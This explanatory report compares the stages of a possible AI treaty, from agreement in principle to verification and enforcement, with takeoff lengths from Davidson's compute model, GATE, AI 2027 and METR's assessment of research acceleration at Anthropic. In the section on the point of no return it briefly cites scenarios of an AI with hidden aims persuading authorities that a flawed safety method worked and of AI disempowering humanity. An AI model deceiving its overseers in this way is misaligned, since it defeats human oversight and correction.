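# Treaty stages compared with modeled AI takeoff lengths

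## What are the treaty stages and takeoff lengths being compared?

In a treaty on advanced AI, governments would agree in writing to limit how companies and states build the most capable AI systems, and to let one another check that the limits hold. Governments have not made one yet. If they try, leaders will have to settle the main terms, diplomats will have to write a text, legislatures will usually have to approve it, and inspectors will need tools to check compliance. Meanwhile, AI developers will keep improving their systems unless something stops them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to surpassing people at nearly all of it. Estimates of its length run from a few months to more than a decade, and the time treaties take varies at least as much. Whether a treaty could come in time therefore depends on which stage of the treaty and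 which part of AI progress are being compared.

### The five stages

Agreement in principle is a public commitment by leaders to the main terms, made in a joint announcement before a full text exists. It gives negotiators a direction and some political cover, but it creates no treaty obligations. The terms can still change a lot, as they did with the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the US Department of Defense, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Gorbachev called for an "interim accord" in November 1985, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 they settled on equal ceilings of 100 warheads. By July 1987 the ceiling had become zero. In September the two sides agreed in principle to complete the treaty by the end of the year, and they signed it on December 8. Agreement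 in principle therefore came about three months before signature, or fourteen months before if Reykjavik counts as the agreement.

Signature is the formal acceptance of a finished text by governments, after which no state can change the wording alone. Whether it binds a state depends on the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* distinguishes two kinds of signature. "Definitive signature" commits a state at once, and governments mostly use it for routine bilateral business. Signature subject to ratification only expresses a willingness to continue the treaty process. An AI treaty with intrusive inspections would hardly be routine, so the safest assumption is that it would also need ratification. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that the time between signature and ratification lets governments win approval at home and pass the laws that the treaty needs.

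A signature of the weaker kind still has some legal effect. Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A signatory that rushed through a huge training run the week before a ban on such runs took effect would arguably breach that duty. Carrying on as before probably would not breach it, although that is most of what a worried rival would want to prevent.

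Entry into force is the date when a treaty's obligations become legally binding on the parties. The treaty normally sets the conditions, such as a number of ratifications, ratification by particular states, or a further delay after ratification. If it sets none, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every negotiating state. That convention took more than ten years to enter into force, from May 1969 to January 1980. The INF Treaty took just under six months from signature, but it could have taken longer. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes fears that election politics would push the Senate's decision into 1989, until an approaching summit in Moscow forced a vote.

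The conditions for entry into force can also hold up a treaty indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has been open for signature since 1996. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it, and nine of them, including China, Russia and the United States, have not. An AI treaty could face the same delay, because the few states whose participation matters most would be the obvious ones to name in such a clause.

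Once in force, a treaty binds its parties to perform it in good faith. It does not bind states that have not joined, and it does not by itself provide a way to detect cheating.

Working verification means inspections, records and technical checks that in practice give each party enough confidence that the others comply. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025) defines verification as the means of reaching a judgment on compliance, and treats it as a continuing process with graded results rather than a yes or no. This stage therefore ends without a formal event, when the parties decide that the evidence is good enough to rely on, and cautious parties will decide that later than trusting ones. Detailed written rules are not enough to complete it. When the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, it had the most detailed verification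 provisions in the history of nuclear arms control, but The Foreign Service Journal notes that on the day it entered into force, much work remained on how inspection and destruction would actually proceed.

Some treaties never reach the verification stage. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, entered into force in 1975 and has 190 parties, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. It has no true compliance or verification mechanism, as Barry de Vries writes in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026). A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention collapsed in 2001, and delegates were still arguing over the wording on verification in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The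 Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The same report credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, so an unverified treaty may well be worth having. It is much less clear that one would be enough between rivals who each believe the other would gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

The fifth stage, enforcement, means detecting a violation, deciding on it and responding in time to matter. It secures what the other four stages are meant to achieve, but unlike them it has no completion date.

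### Takeoff and its length

The length of takeoff depends on where it is defined to start and end. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to automate the tasks and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace the people now doing the work. Both milestones therefore describe what AI could do, and actual employment or output may lag behind.

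Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". One or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach a 5% threshold. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, and much of what a takeoff estimate is meant to capture would have happened.

Other writers use other milestones. Davidson notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, so everything Davidson counts as takeoff happens before Bostrom's starting point. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This test classifies takeoffs but doesn't measure their length.

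The choice of milestones matters a good deal even within one report. Davidson's simulations give a median of about three years for tasks in the general economy, but 4.3 years when the same two percentages refer to tasks in AI research and development. For the step from AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to AI that greatly surpasses them, Davidson's best guess is under a year. A reader could therefore correctly quote either "less than one year" or "more than four" from the same report. A takeoff length means little without its milestones, and comparing two lengths with different milestones can be worse than having only one length.

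Takeoff length is also different from the date at which takeoff begins. A three-year takeoff could start next year or in 2040, and the start date matters a great deal to a government that wants a treaty in place beforehand. In Davidson's model, if AI that can do all cognitive tasks turns out to be easier to develop, takeoff tends to be shorter as well as earlier, so the takeoffs that give diplomats the least time to prepare also tend to be the quickest. They are shorter because there is less distance to cover between the milestones, and because developers can cover more of it by giving their largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips, which is still small when an early takeoff starts.

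### The time available to diplomats

The time diplomats have to work on a treaty starts when governments become willing to consider drastic measures and ends when such measures can no longer help. This period doesn't include all of takeoff, but it may include time outside it.

Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, called the start a "risk awareness moment" in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023). It is the point from which the people who matter for a decision worry enough about extreme AI risk that drastic measures "become possible, though not inevitable". Who those people are depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be alarmed, whereas a treaty would need alarm among officials in the important governments and perhaps the public. Guest leaves open whether an accident, a book or something else causes the alarm.

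The moment may never come. Guest gives the example of a takeoff so fast that the public has no chance to change its mind. Alarm also doesn't guarantee a treaty, because governments may doubt each other's promises or decide that AI's benefits justify the danger. Even if the moment does come, there is reason to expect little time after it. Two likely causes of alarm are an AI system that does serious harm and AI systems that look very powerful. If systems have reached that level, ones capable of irreversible catastrophe may not be far off.

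The end is the point of no return, after which no agreement can meaningfully reduce the risk. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* describes it as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk, but adds that it will probably be an extended period rather than a literal day. It need not be dramatic. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI system with hidden aims merely helps persuade the authorities that a defective safety method worked. In another, AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that societies can no longer handle the problem.

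Kokotajlo mainly argues against using economic growth as a yardstick. Growth speeds up some time after AI acquires one set of abilities, and the point of no return arrives some time after AI acquires another, so the point of no return could come years before or after growth speeds up. Kokotajlo offers these arguments as reasons for doubt, not as proof that the point of no return will come first. The same reasoning applies to milestones based on automation. Davidson thinks that by the 100% mark AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently "if it wanted to", which makes the end of takeoff a tolerable proxy for the point of no return. The proxy is imperfect because humans could lose control earlier, or might never lose it if the systems turn out to be safe.

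The time available for diplomacy can be shorter or longer than takeoff itself. Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff lasts three years and the point of no return comes six months before it ends. If governments become alarmed one year into takeoff, diplomats have eighteen months. If governments become alarmed two years before takeoff begins, diplomats have four and a half years.

### The comparison as an inequality

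If the stages follow one another, a treaty with working verification comes in time only if

**A + F + V < W**

A is the time from the trigger to a signed text, including any agreement in principle along the way. F is the time from signature to entry into force, and V is the time from entry into force until verification works. W is the time from the trigger to the point of no return. The natural trigger is the risk awareness moment, but another event, such as the opening of formal talks, could be used if both sides of the inequality are measured from it.

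Adding the three terms gives the slow case, because some of the work can overlap. Verification can overlap the most. The CTBTO reports that more than 90% of the test-ban treaty's 337 monitoring facilities already operate, and the network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea declared, although the treaty is not in force. A treaty can also take legal effect early, because Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply all or part of it provisionally while they wait for ratifications, although a state can normally end this by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

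Suppose a treaty takes two years to negotiate and sign and one more to enter into force, and its verification system takes two years to build. Done in sequence, these stages take five years. If building starts one year into the negotiations, everything is ready after three.

Some steps cannot be moved earlier in this way. Legislatures cannot ratify a text that negotiators have not finished, and builders need to know roughly what the treaty will require them to measure. Access is the hardest part to move earlier because states seldom admit foreign inspectors before they have to. Under the test-ban treaty, on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, regardless of how many seismic stations are running.

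Enforcement does not belong in the sum, because the parties may need to respond to violations at any time while the treaty lasts. The INF Treaty entered into force in 1988, and the United States declared Russia in violation of it in 2014, suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August. The parties would need to agree on procedures and penalties beforehand, and the time for that counts as part of the negotiations. Enforcement must also pass a separate test. Detection, decision and response together must take less time than the violator's breakout time, which is how long a party that starts to cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability. A treaty could satisfy the inequality with years to spare and still fail this test.

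## How long does takeoff last in compute-centric economic models?

The time left for diplomacy depends heavily on how fast AI moves from partial to full automation. In 2023 Davidson estimated how long this takes by treating takeoff as a distance that AI developers cover at some speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the number of operations an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the hardware. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the world's largest training run.

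### The distance from 20% to 100%

Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, so training AI that can do all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them. In the model's best-guess run, 10^32 operations are enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them, using 2020-quality algorithms. Davidson thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

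The evidence is indirect and conflicting. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI across the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude wide. A comparison with human brains suggests a much narrower gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, and if that held for a brain ten times as large (an extrapolation Davidson calls heroic), the gap would be only one or two orders of magnitude. But this comparison puts ability on a single scale. Computers can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a fairly limited system might take over a fifth of cognitive work long before any system could do the rest.

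Training methods could widen the gap further. If the easiest tasks need practice attempts of only ten seconds and the hardest need attempts that last a month, that difference alone adds about five orders of magnitude. The difficulty of automating only part of a job could also narrow the gap, because an AI good enough to justify reorganising the work may already be close to doing the whole job.

### The speed at which developers cover it

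Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Davidson modeled algorithmic efficiency and operations per dollar with semi-endogenous growth models, in which research improves technology but each further gain takes more effort than the last. In the simplest form, the level of technology is proportional to R^r, where R is all research spending to date and r is the return to research. Davidson used historical data to estimate an r of about 5 for hardware and about 1.25 for software. Doubling cumulative spending on hardware research therefore doubles operations per dollar about five times, while doubling it for software research doubles algorithmic efficiency little more than once.

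Davidson expected investors to "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and to raise their spending quickly from then on. The table shows the growth that would follow while humans still did all the research.

| What grows | Doubling time after investors wake up | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Operations per dollar | 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10 |
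| World spending on computing | 3 years | 0.10 |
| Largest run's share of the world's computing | about 1 year, up to a cap | 0.31 |

These add up to about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, close to Davidson's rounded figure of 0.7. (Davidson describes the last item as both threefold growth and a 72% growth rate. The table uses 72%, compounded continuously, which brings the sum closer to Davidson's.) Once the largest run's share reaches its cap, the total drops to about 0.4 a year. If the growing share covers one of the four orders and the other three are crossed at 0.4 a year, takeoff lasts about eight years.

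A narrower gap shortens takeoff more than proportionally. If the gap were two orders of magnitude, the growing share would cover half of it, and Davidson estimated that crossing it would take two to three years.

### AI labour in AI research

The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation built on this framework, adds AI systems that do part of the research. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by 1/(1−x). AI systems can also do their tasks in far greater volume than people did, although the tasks that still need people limit the benefit. With Davidson's preferred setting for this bottleneck, the total boost cannot exceed 1/(1−x)^3. Automating 20% of tasks would therefore speed up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64.

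When AI speeds up research, effective compute rises sooner, and larger training runs then automate more tasks, which speeds up research again. Automation also enlarges the economy, which pays for more chips. Davidson's self-described "wild guess" is that even with unlimited AI labour, a shortage of machinery would cap the boost to hardware research at around 100-fold. A shortage of computing power for experiments would still limit software research.

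In the best-guess run, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research or the wider economy, and about 5 years if it does contribute. The 12-year figure is longer than the earlier estimate of eight years because the full simulation includes further delays, such as the time it takes for a better chip design to reach production.

### A median of three years and a wide spread

Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation in the general economy, for runs in which full automation arrives by 2100. Its third column comes from a second set of runs in which full automation typically needs about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36.

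| Share of outcomes at or below | Main runs | Runs with lower compute needs | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical guide to the online version, gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. Its median date for full automation is 2045, compared with 2043 in Davidson's report. The difference between 2.9 and 3.6 years matters little given a spread from under one year to more than twelve.

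Lower compute needs have a larger effect, bringing the median date forward to about 2034 and cutting the median takeoff to 1.7 years. For someone who now expects full automation in the early 2030s or sooner, that column is probably a better starting point than the well-known three-year figure.

Davidson thinks a takeoff of less than a year is about ten percentage points more likely than the simulation implies, mostly because he allows for a sudden jump in ability, which the simulation excludes. But he also expects takeoff to generally last about 30% longer than in the simulation, which leaves out the time it takes to gather data, put AI to work in research and move people to new tasks.

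The 10,000-fold gap and the three-year median in Davidson's abstract come from different runs. Combining them would overstate the growth in effective compute, at about 21-fold a year. The run with the 10,000-fold gap lasts five years, so effective compute grows about 6.3-fold a year. In the random draws the median gap was smaller, about 2,000-fold, because Davidson rejected draws which implied that AI had already automated more of the economy than it actually had. Crossing that gap in 2.9 years takes growth of about 14-fold a year, compared with about threefold from human effort alone.

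The length of takeoff also depends heavily on the growth rate and the size of the gap. At a steady 6.3-fold a year, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes 2.5 years to cross and a gap of six takes 7.5 years. At 21-fold a year, the same gaps take 1.5 and 4.5 years.

In the simulation, algorithmic progress accelerates sharply as full automation approaches. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for algorithmic efficiency is 2.9 years, and at five years before, it is still 2.4 years. It falls to 1.2 years when two years remain and to 0.2 years, about ten weeks, when one year remains. Governments that wait for an unmistakable acceleration before negotiating would see it only in the last year or two.

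Economic statistics could give an even later warning, since output lags behind what AI could do. Davidson expected the gap between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than the simulation suggests. He thought AI might even be able to kill everyone before it added that much.

### GATE and the tasks that resist automation

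Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) puts Davidson's gap into a fuller model of the world economy. Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner divides world output each year among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of household consumption over time. Spending on AI makes automation happen sooner, which raises output, and the planner can reinvest the extra output.

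*GATE* (2025) sets full automation at 10^36.5 operations by default, and the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25. The gap covers 55% of the distance between these two figures on a logarithmic scale, or about six orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's four. Within the gap, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Epoch AI's researchers based the gap partly on a trend of growth of five orders of magnitude in a decade. At that rate, crossing the gap would take about 12 years, or less if automation led to more investment.

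The headline results from GATE, Epoch AI's model, use looser milestones than Davidson's. Within two decades, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks, and the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade. Neither figure measures the time from 20% to 100% automation, so GATE does not show that Davidson's three-year takeoff should be ten years.

GATE's dates also deserve little weight. In the default run, the model's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, call that growth figure extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Accounting for investor uncertainty and research benefits that investors cannot capture lowers initial spending only to about 15% of world output. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that do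 not represent its own expectations.

GATE is more useful for judging how much the remaining human tasks slow everything down. Potlogea and Ho found that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. When they added investor uncertainty, uncaptured research benefits and workers who cannot change jobs, growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation, a smaller effect than they had expected from these obstacles.

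The strength of the bottleneck depends on how well an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. GATE's default setting is a little more pessimistic than Davidson's. If AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, total labour input rises at most eightfold with Davidson's setting and about sixfold with GATE's. At the pessimistic end of GATE's range, it rises only about 2.3-fold. Using that pessimistic value in a model of research would remove most of the feedback's strength during the middle of takeoff, but the effect would shrink as AI took over the last tasks.

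Both models also assume that enough compute will eventually automate any task. GATE leaves out the robots that physical work would need, and neither model includes data as an input. Compute may also be harder to use at large scale. The GATE paper cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Better algorithms could still raise effective compute past that point, but extra chips would contribute less than the models assume.

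### A feedback loop in software alone

In the fastest scenarios, AI improves its own algorithms much faster than anyone can build chips. GATE cannot produce these scenarios because its planner has to pay for software progress. The GATE paper's figures for returns imply that spending must rise almost fivefold with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to keep the doublings at the same pace. Potlogea and Ho note that efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude in one year would require an economy growing by more than 1,000% a year.

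Davidson expected AI to greatly surpass people within a year of full automation because of this kind of loop. Human researchers were already doubling algorithmic efficiency roughly once a year, at least in the areas where it had been measured. Full automation would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and the AI researchers would need no sleep and might think much faster than people. Davidson concluded that the first doubling after full automation might take a month or less.

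Eth and Davidson studied the loop for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the amount of hardware stays constant. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again. Progress accelerates if this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the simple growth model, this happens when r, the return to software research, is greater than one.

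Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above one. In that case, the first fully automated AI researchers could produce far more advanced systems within months, without any new chips.

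The same growth model gives a rough estimate of how much progress would fit into a year. If research labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes about 13% less time than the last with Davidson's r of 1.25, and about 19% more with an r of 0.8. The table shows how many doublings this gives in the first year after full automation, when human researchers would have managed about one.

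| Time to first doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.8 | 12 | unlimited within 8 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

"Unlimited" appears because the formula has no ceiling, though real algorithms would reach one. The other entries are more informative. They show that the size of the initial boost matters at least as much as whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards (r above one), which is the subject of much of the debate. With an r of 0.8 and a first doubling in one month, the year would still contain almost seven years' worth of software progress at the earlier pace. With an r of 1.25 and a first doubling in three months, it would contain only about five.

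A shortage of compute for experiments could weaken both. AI researchers need to test their ideas, and with fixed hardware a larger workforce has to share the same chips. At an r of 1.25, progress accelerates only if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises useful research input by more than 74%. A moderate shortage of compute could push the increase below that threshold. Training time is another obstacle, since a new generation of AI that takes months to train cannot improve itself every few weeks. Eth and Davidson answer that with more efficient algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less compute, so developers could keep shortening them. That is plausible, but shortening them would use up some of the efficiency gains that would otherwise make the next generation more capable.

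Extra researchers also get in each other's way. In Davidson's 2023 sensitivity analysis, the penalty for running research in parallel had the third-largest effect on takeoff length, after the compute needed for full automation and the width of the gap. The return to software research came fourth. Phil Trammell, whose essay appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series, thinks models of this kind are missing a parameter for the technology for working in parallel.

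Nobody knows the upper limit on algorithmic efficiency. The GATE paper gives its default as 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 times in another, and calls the figure highly speculative. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its estimates on interviews about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. In the discussion of that work, its author accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, which would raise the estimated probability of very large explosions.

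The historical data are weak too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for such an explosion, and calls for targeted experiments instead of more attempts to fit old trends. Any precise value of r is open to this criticism. For instance, GATE's researchers based one of their two parameters for software returns on a chess program because the data for it were by far the best.

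On the other hand, Eth and Davidson's estimate is cautious in assuming fixed hardware, because they expect chips to keep improving while the software loop runs. Software is also only one of the three feedback loops that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill examine in *Three types of intelligence explosion*.

### The main criticism of Davidson's model

The main published criticism of the 2023 model starts from how its code sets the compute needed for each level of automation. Users choose how much compute full automation needs and how wide the gap is. A formula then calculates the compute needed for every other level, spreading out the easy tasks in proportion to the gap.

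Oddly, this means that raising the compute estimate for the hardest tasks makes investors in the model scale up spending earlier. Suppose someone decides that full automation needs 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, 10^39 operations instead of 10^36, but keeps the estimate for 20% of tasks at 10^32. The gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. In the model, the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks then falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, a twelvefold drop, although nothing has changed about the easy tasks. As a result, investors start scaling up about two and a half years earlier.

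That flaw affects dates more directly than takeoff length. Takeoff begins at 20% automation, so the formula for easier tasks affects its length only through the investment and automated research that have built up by then. In one test, with almost no gap between 20% and 100% automation, a corrected formula shifted the date of full automation by about two years but takeoff length by only about 0.1 years. This is a weak test, because takeoff in it lasts less than a year with either formula, and a wide gap gives early investment more time to affect takeoff length.

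Davidson claims that takeoff can hardly last for decades unless full automation is extremely difficult, because AI able to do 20% of cognitive work would attract so much money, and speed up research so much, that the rest would follow within about ten years. A broader objection is that later tasks might depend on data that nobody has collected. AI could then take over the easy work and stall, and disappointed investors could cut their spending. In that case, takeoff would last a long time even if full automation needed only modest compute. Davidson's model cannot produce this outcome because it leaves out data and assumes that investment keeps rising once investors recognize AI's potential.

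Davidson listed both omissions as limitations and allowed a 10% chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years, while the simulation's 90th percentile is 12.5 years. Investors have not pulled back so far. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. This supports Davidson's assumption for the approach to takeoff, but it is weak evidence of what investors would do if progress stalled halfway through. The objection is therefore a good reason to give long takeoffs more probability than the simulation does, but a much weaker reason to move the median.

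## How long does takeoff last in scenario forecasts and recent measurements?

Davidson's three-year median depends on how fast effective compute grows and how wide a gap it is assumed to cross. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, instead estimates when AI will be able to write all of an AI company's code, how soon it could then take over the rest of the research, and how long these automated researchers would need to build something far more capable than any person. These milestones come later than Davidson's 20% starting point, so the times between them leave out the early part of takeoff.

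### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company. In the ending where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives nine months after AI takes over coding.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 5 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 3 |
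| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 1 |

A superhuman coder is worth as much to a company as having 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher makes the human researchers unnecessary too. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's writers, has superintelligence arriving "by early 2028", so the last date could easily be a month or two later.

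The forecasters got these intervals by estimating how long each step would take human researchers without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up along the way. For example, a step that would take people four years takes four months if AI makes research 12 times as fast. A modest error in the speed-up changes the interval a lot, and there was very little data on the speed-up in 2025.

The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, the dates assume that no government or company deliberately slows development, so they describe the time available to diplomats if no agreement has yet slowed it.

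*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

### The AI Futures Model

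By then, AI Futures Project had already replaced the scenario's forecasting method with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation that begins with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. AI then has to acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it counts as a superhuman AI researcher and can do all the company's AI research. The last stage ends at superintelligence, which the group now defines more exactly as AI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

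With Lifland's settings, the simulation gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Lifland's own forecast is faster, at 30% and 60%, which puts the median between one and three years, compared with over three in the simulation. The simulation leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, as well as the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

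Both are slower than *AI 2027*, mainly because the group changed its view of how quickly research taste improves. In the old model's median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if taste is the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings would take six and a half months at the old ratio and more than four years at the new one. The simulation also includes better coding and additional chips, which would shorten the second figure.

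The group was very uncertain about this ratio. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings still get faster, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. That 17% rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives as early as 2027. Early takeoffs tend to be short, as in Davidson's model, but for a different reason. If AI labour has a large effect on research, the automated coder arrives sooner and progress after it is also faster.

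Kokotajlo doubts that connection because a late takeoff could be extremely fast. By then companies would have huge stocks of chips, and the first methods to succeed would probably use them inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. He also trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than disputes about the values of the model's inputs.

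*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has a much longer takeoff because governments deliberately prolong it. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group presents the deal as a recommendation, so those eleven years don't show how long takeoff would last without one. Without the deal, the group expects companies to build AI smarter than humans in every way within one to ten years.

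### The acceleration at Anthropic

Until late 2026, estimates of the speed-up from AI were mostly guesswork. The best evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

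The central estimate is a 1.9-fold increase in pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines scores on many tests. It depends on how METR's analysts use the data, and other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, which would make the recent speed-up look too large. It could also mean other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

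METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They guess that AI now causes about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

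Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The available test scores cover tasks with clear answers, and models have begun to reach the top of the scale on some of those tests. But METR's staff saw the redacted material and still reached this conclusion, which some of them had not expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could instead suggest one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

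Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration: observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had considered it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

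Whether this means takeoff has begun depends on which milestone marks its start. In Davidson's model, a doubling of research speed corresponds to AI that can do between 20% and 50% of research tasks. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, about 80% of METR's estimate. Overall progress also depends on chips and other inputs that AI labour has sped up less, so the effect on research itself is probably larger.

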